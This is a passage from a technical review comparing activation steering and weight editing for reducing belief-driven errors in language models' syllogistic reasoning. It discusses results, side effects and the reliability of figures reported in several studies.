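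For Llama 3.2 3B, no single value of *α* helped. Conditional steering stores the activations for the training arguments and finds those most similar to the activation for a new argument. It then steers the model towards "valid" or "invalid", whichever label most of the matching training arguments have. The gain of 15 points is impressive, but the stored examples act as a classifier, and a system could output the classifier's answer directly without steering the model. The experiment shows that the activations contain information about validity that the model does not fully use, as Bertolazzi and colleagues' steering experiments also suggest.

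Valentino and colleagues also checked for side effects by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On English text, steering raised perplexity by 2.0% for Llama 3.2 1B and 8.6% for Gemma 2 9B. On the multi-step deductions in PrOntoQA, the same vectors raised accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% for the Llama model and from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. Gemma's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 52.2%, close to what guessing would achieve. A vector that reduces one bias in syllogisms can therefore make a model worse at other deductions, even when its effect on general text is modest.

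#### A debiasing vector

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that validity and plausibility correspond to similar directions in a model's activations. To correct the model's validity judgments, they use a third vector, which is the average activation when judging whether arguments are valid minus the average when judging whether statements are true. They multiply this vector by 1.5 and add it to the activations at one layer while the model judges validity. This is meant to move the activations away from features connected with plausibility, but the vector may also reflect other differences between the two prompts.

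In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy hardly changed (81.62% to 82.21%). These two results together imply that the vector introduced new errors. On their measure, the content effect equals the average accuracy where belief agrees with logic minus the average accuracy where they conflict. Overall accuracy is the average of the same two numbers, which makes it possible to recover both:

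| | Belief agrees with logic | Belief conflicts with logic |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 99.0% | 64.2% |
| After steering | 85.8% | 78.6% |

The model got 14 points better on the arguments where believability had misled it, but 13 points worse on those it had previously handled almost perfectly, which is poor locality by Lei and colleagues' standard. Its judgments depend less on content but are hardly more reliable.

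The result for Qwen3-14B looks much better, with the content effect falling from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rising from 86.54% to 96.70%. But the main results also report 96.70% accuracy for the same model with written reasoning and no steering, while an appendix reports 98.47% for written reasoning. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error. The content effects for steering and written reasoning differ, so the content effect was not copied, but the steered accuracy needs confirmation.

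For each model, the researchers chose a layer where the intervention reduced the content effect without a large loss of accuracy. If they used the same items to choose the layer and report the result, the gains are probably somewhat too high. They report that, across the ten models, the method can reduce the content effect without sacrificing overall accuracy, but that average can hide cases where the method corrects some errors and introduces others, as in Qwen2.5-32B.

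### Choosing between an edit and steering

A weight edit is suited to correcting a fault in one inference pattern, such as denying the antecedent. The steering vectors in these studies act on validity judgments in general, so they can reduce a bias across many forms of syllogism but cannot target a single fallacy. Conditional steering could in principle act only on a particular pattern, but it would need a reliable way to recognise that pattern in ordinary text.

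Steering is easier to undo than a weight edit. It ends when the program stops adding the vector, and a developer can restrict it to questions about validity. A weight edit applies to every conversation until somebody restores the old weights. A LoRA edit can also be removed, because its added matrices are separate from the original weights, but REdit's reshaping changes the original weights as well.

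Because edits persist, their side effects can accumulate. Lei and colleagues measured each edit separately. If ten successive edits each preserved 94.3% of the correct answers on other patterns, and the losses were independent, only about 56% of those answers would survive (0.943¹⁰). More could survive if the edits repeatedly damaged the same answers, or fewer if each edit made the next one more disruptive. A developer correcting ten patterns would need to test the edits together.

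These experiments also do not show how the methods would affect large reasoning models. Lei and colleagues edited models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Valentino and colleagues steered models with up to 9 billion. Bertolazzi and colleagues included larger models and the Qwen3 reasoning models, but applied the debiasing vector only when the models answered without written reasoning. With written reasoning, Qwen3-14B's content effect was already close to zero, so the vector would have little to correct.

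All three studies tested their corrections on short answers. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, so experimenters would have to decide whether to steer every word or only the final verdict, and small disturbances could build up over the longer text. The most informative test of a weight edit would be to correct "denying the antecedent" using direct answers, then have the model write proofs and check each step with a solver. The model might reject the fallacy when asked about it and still use it in a proof.
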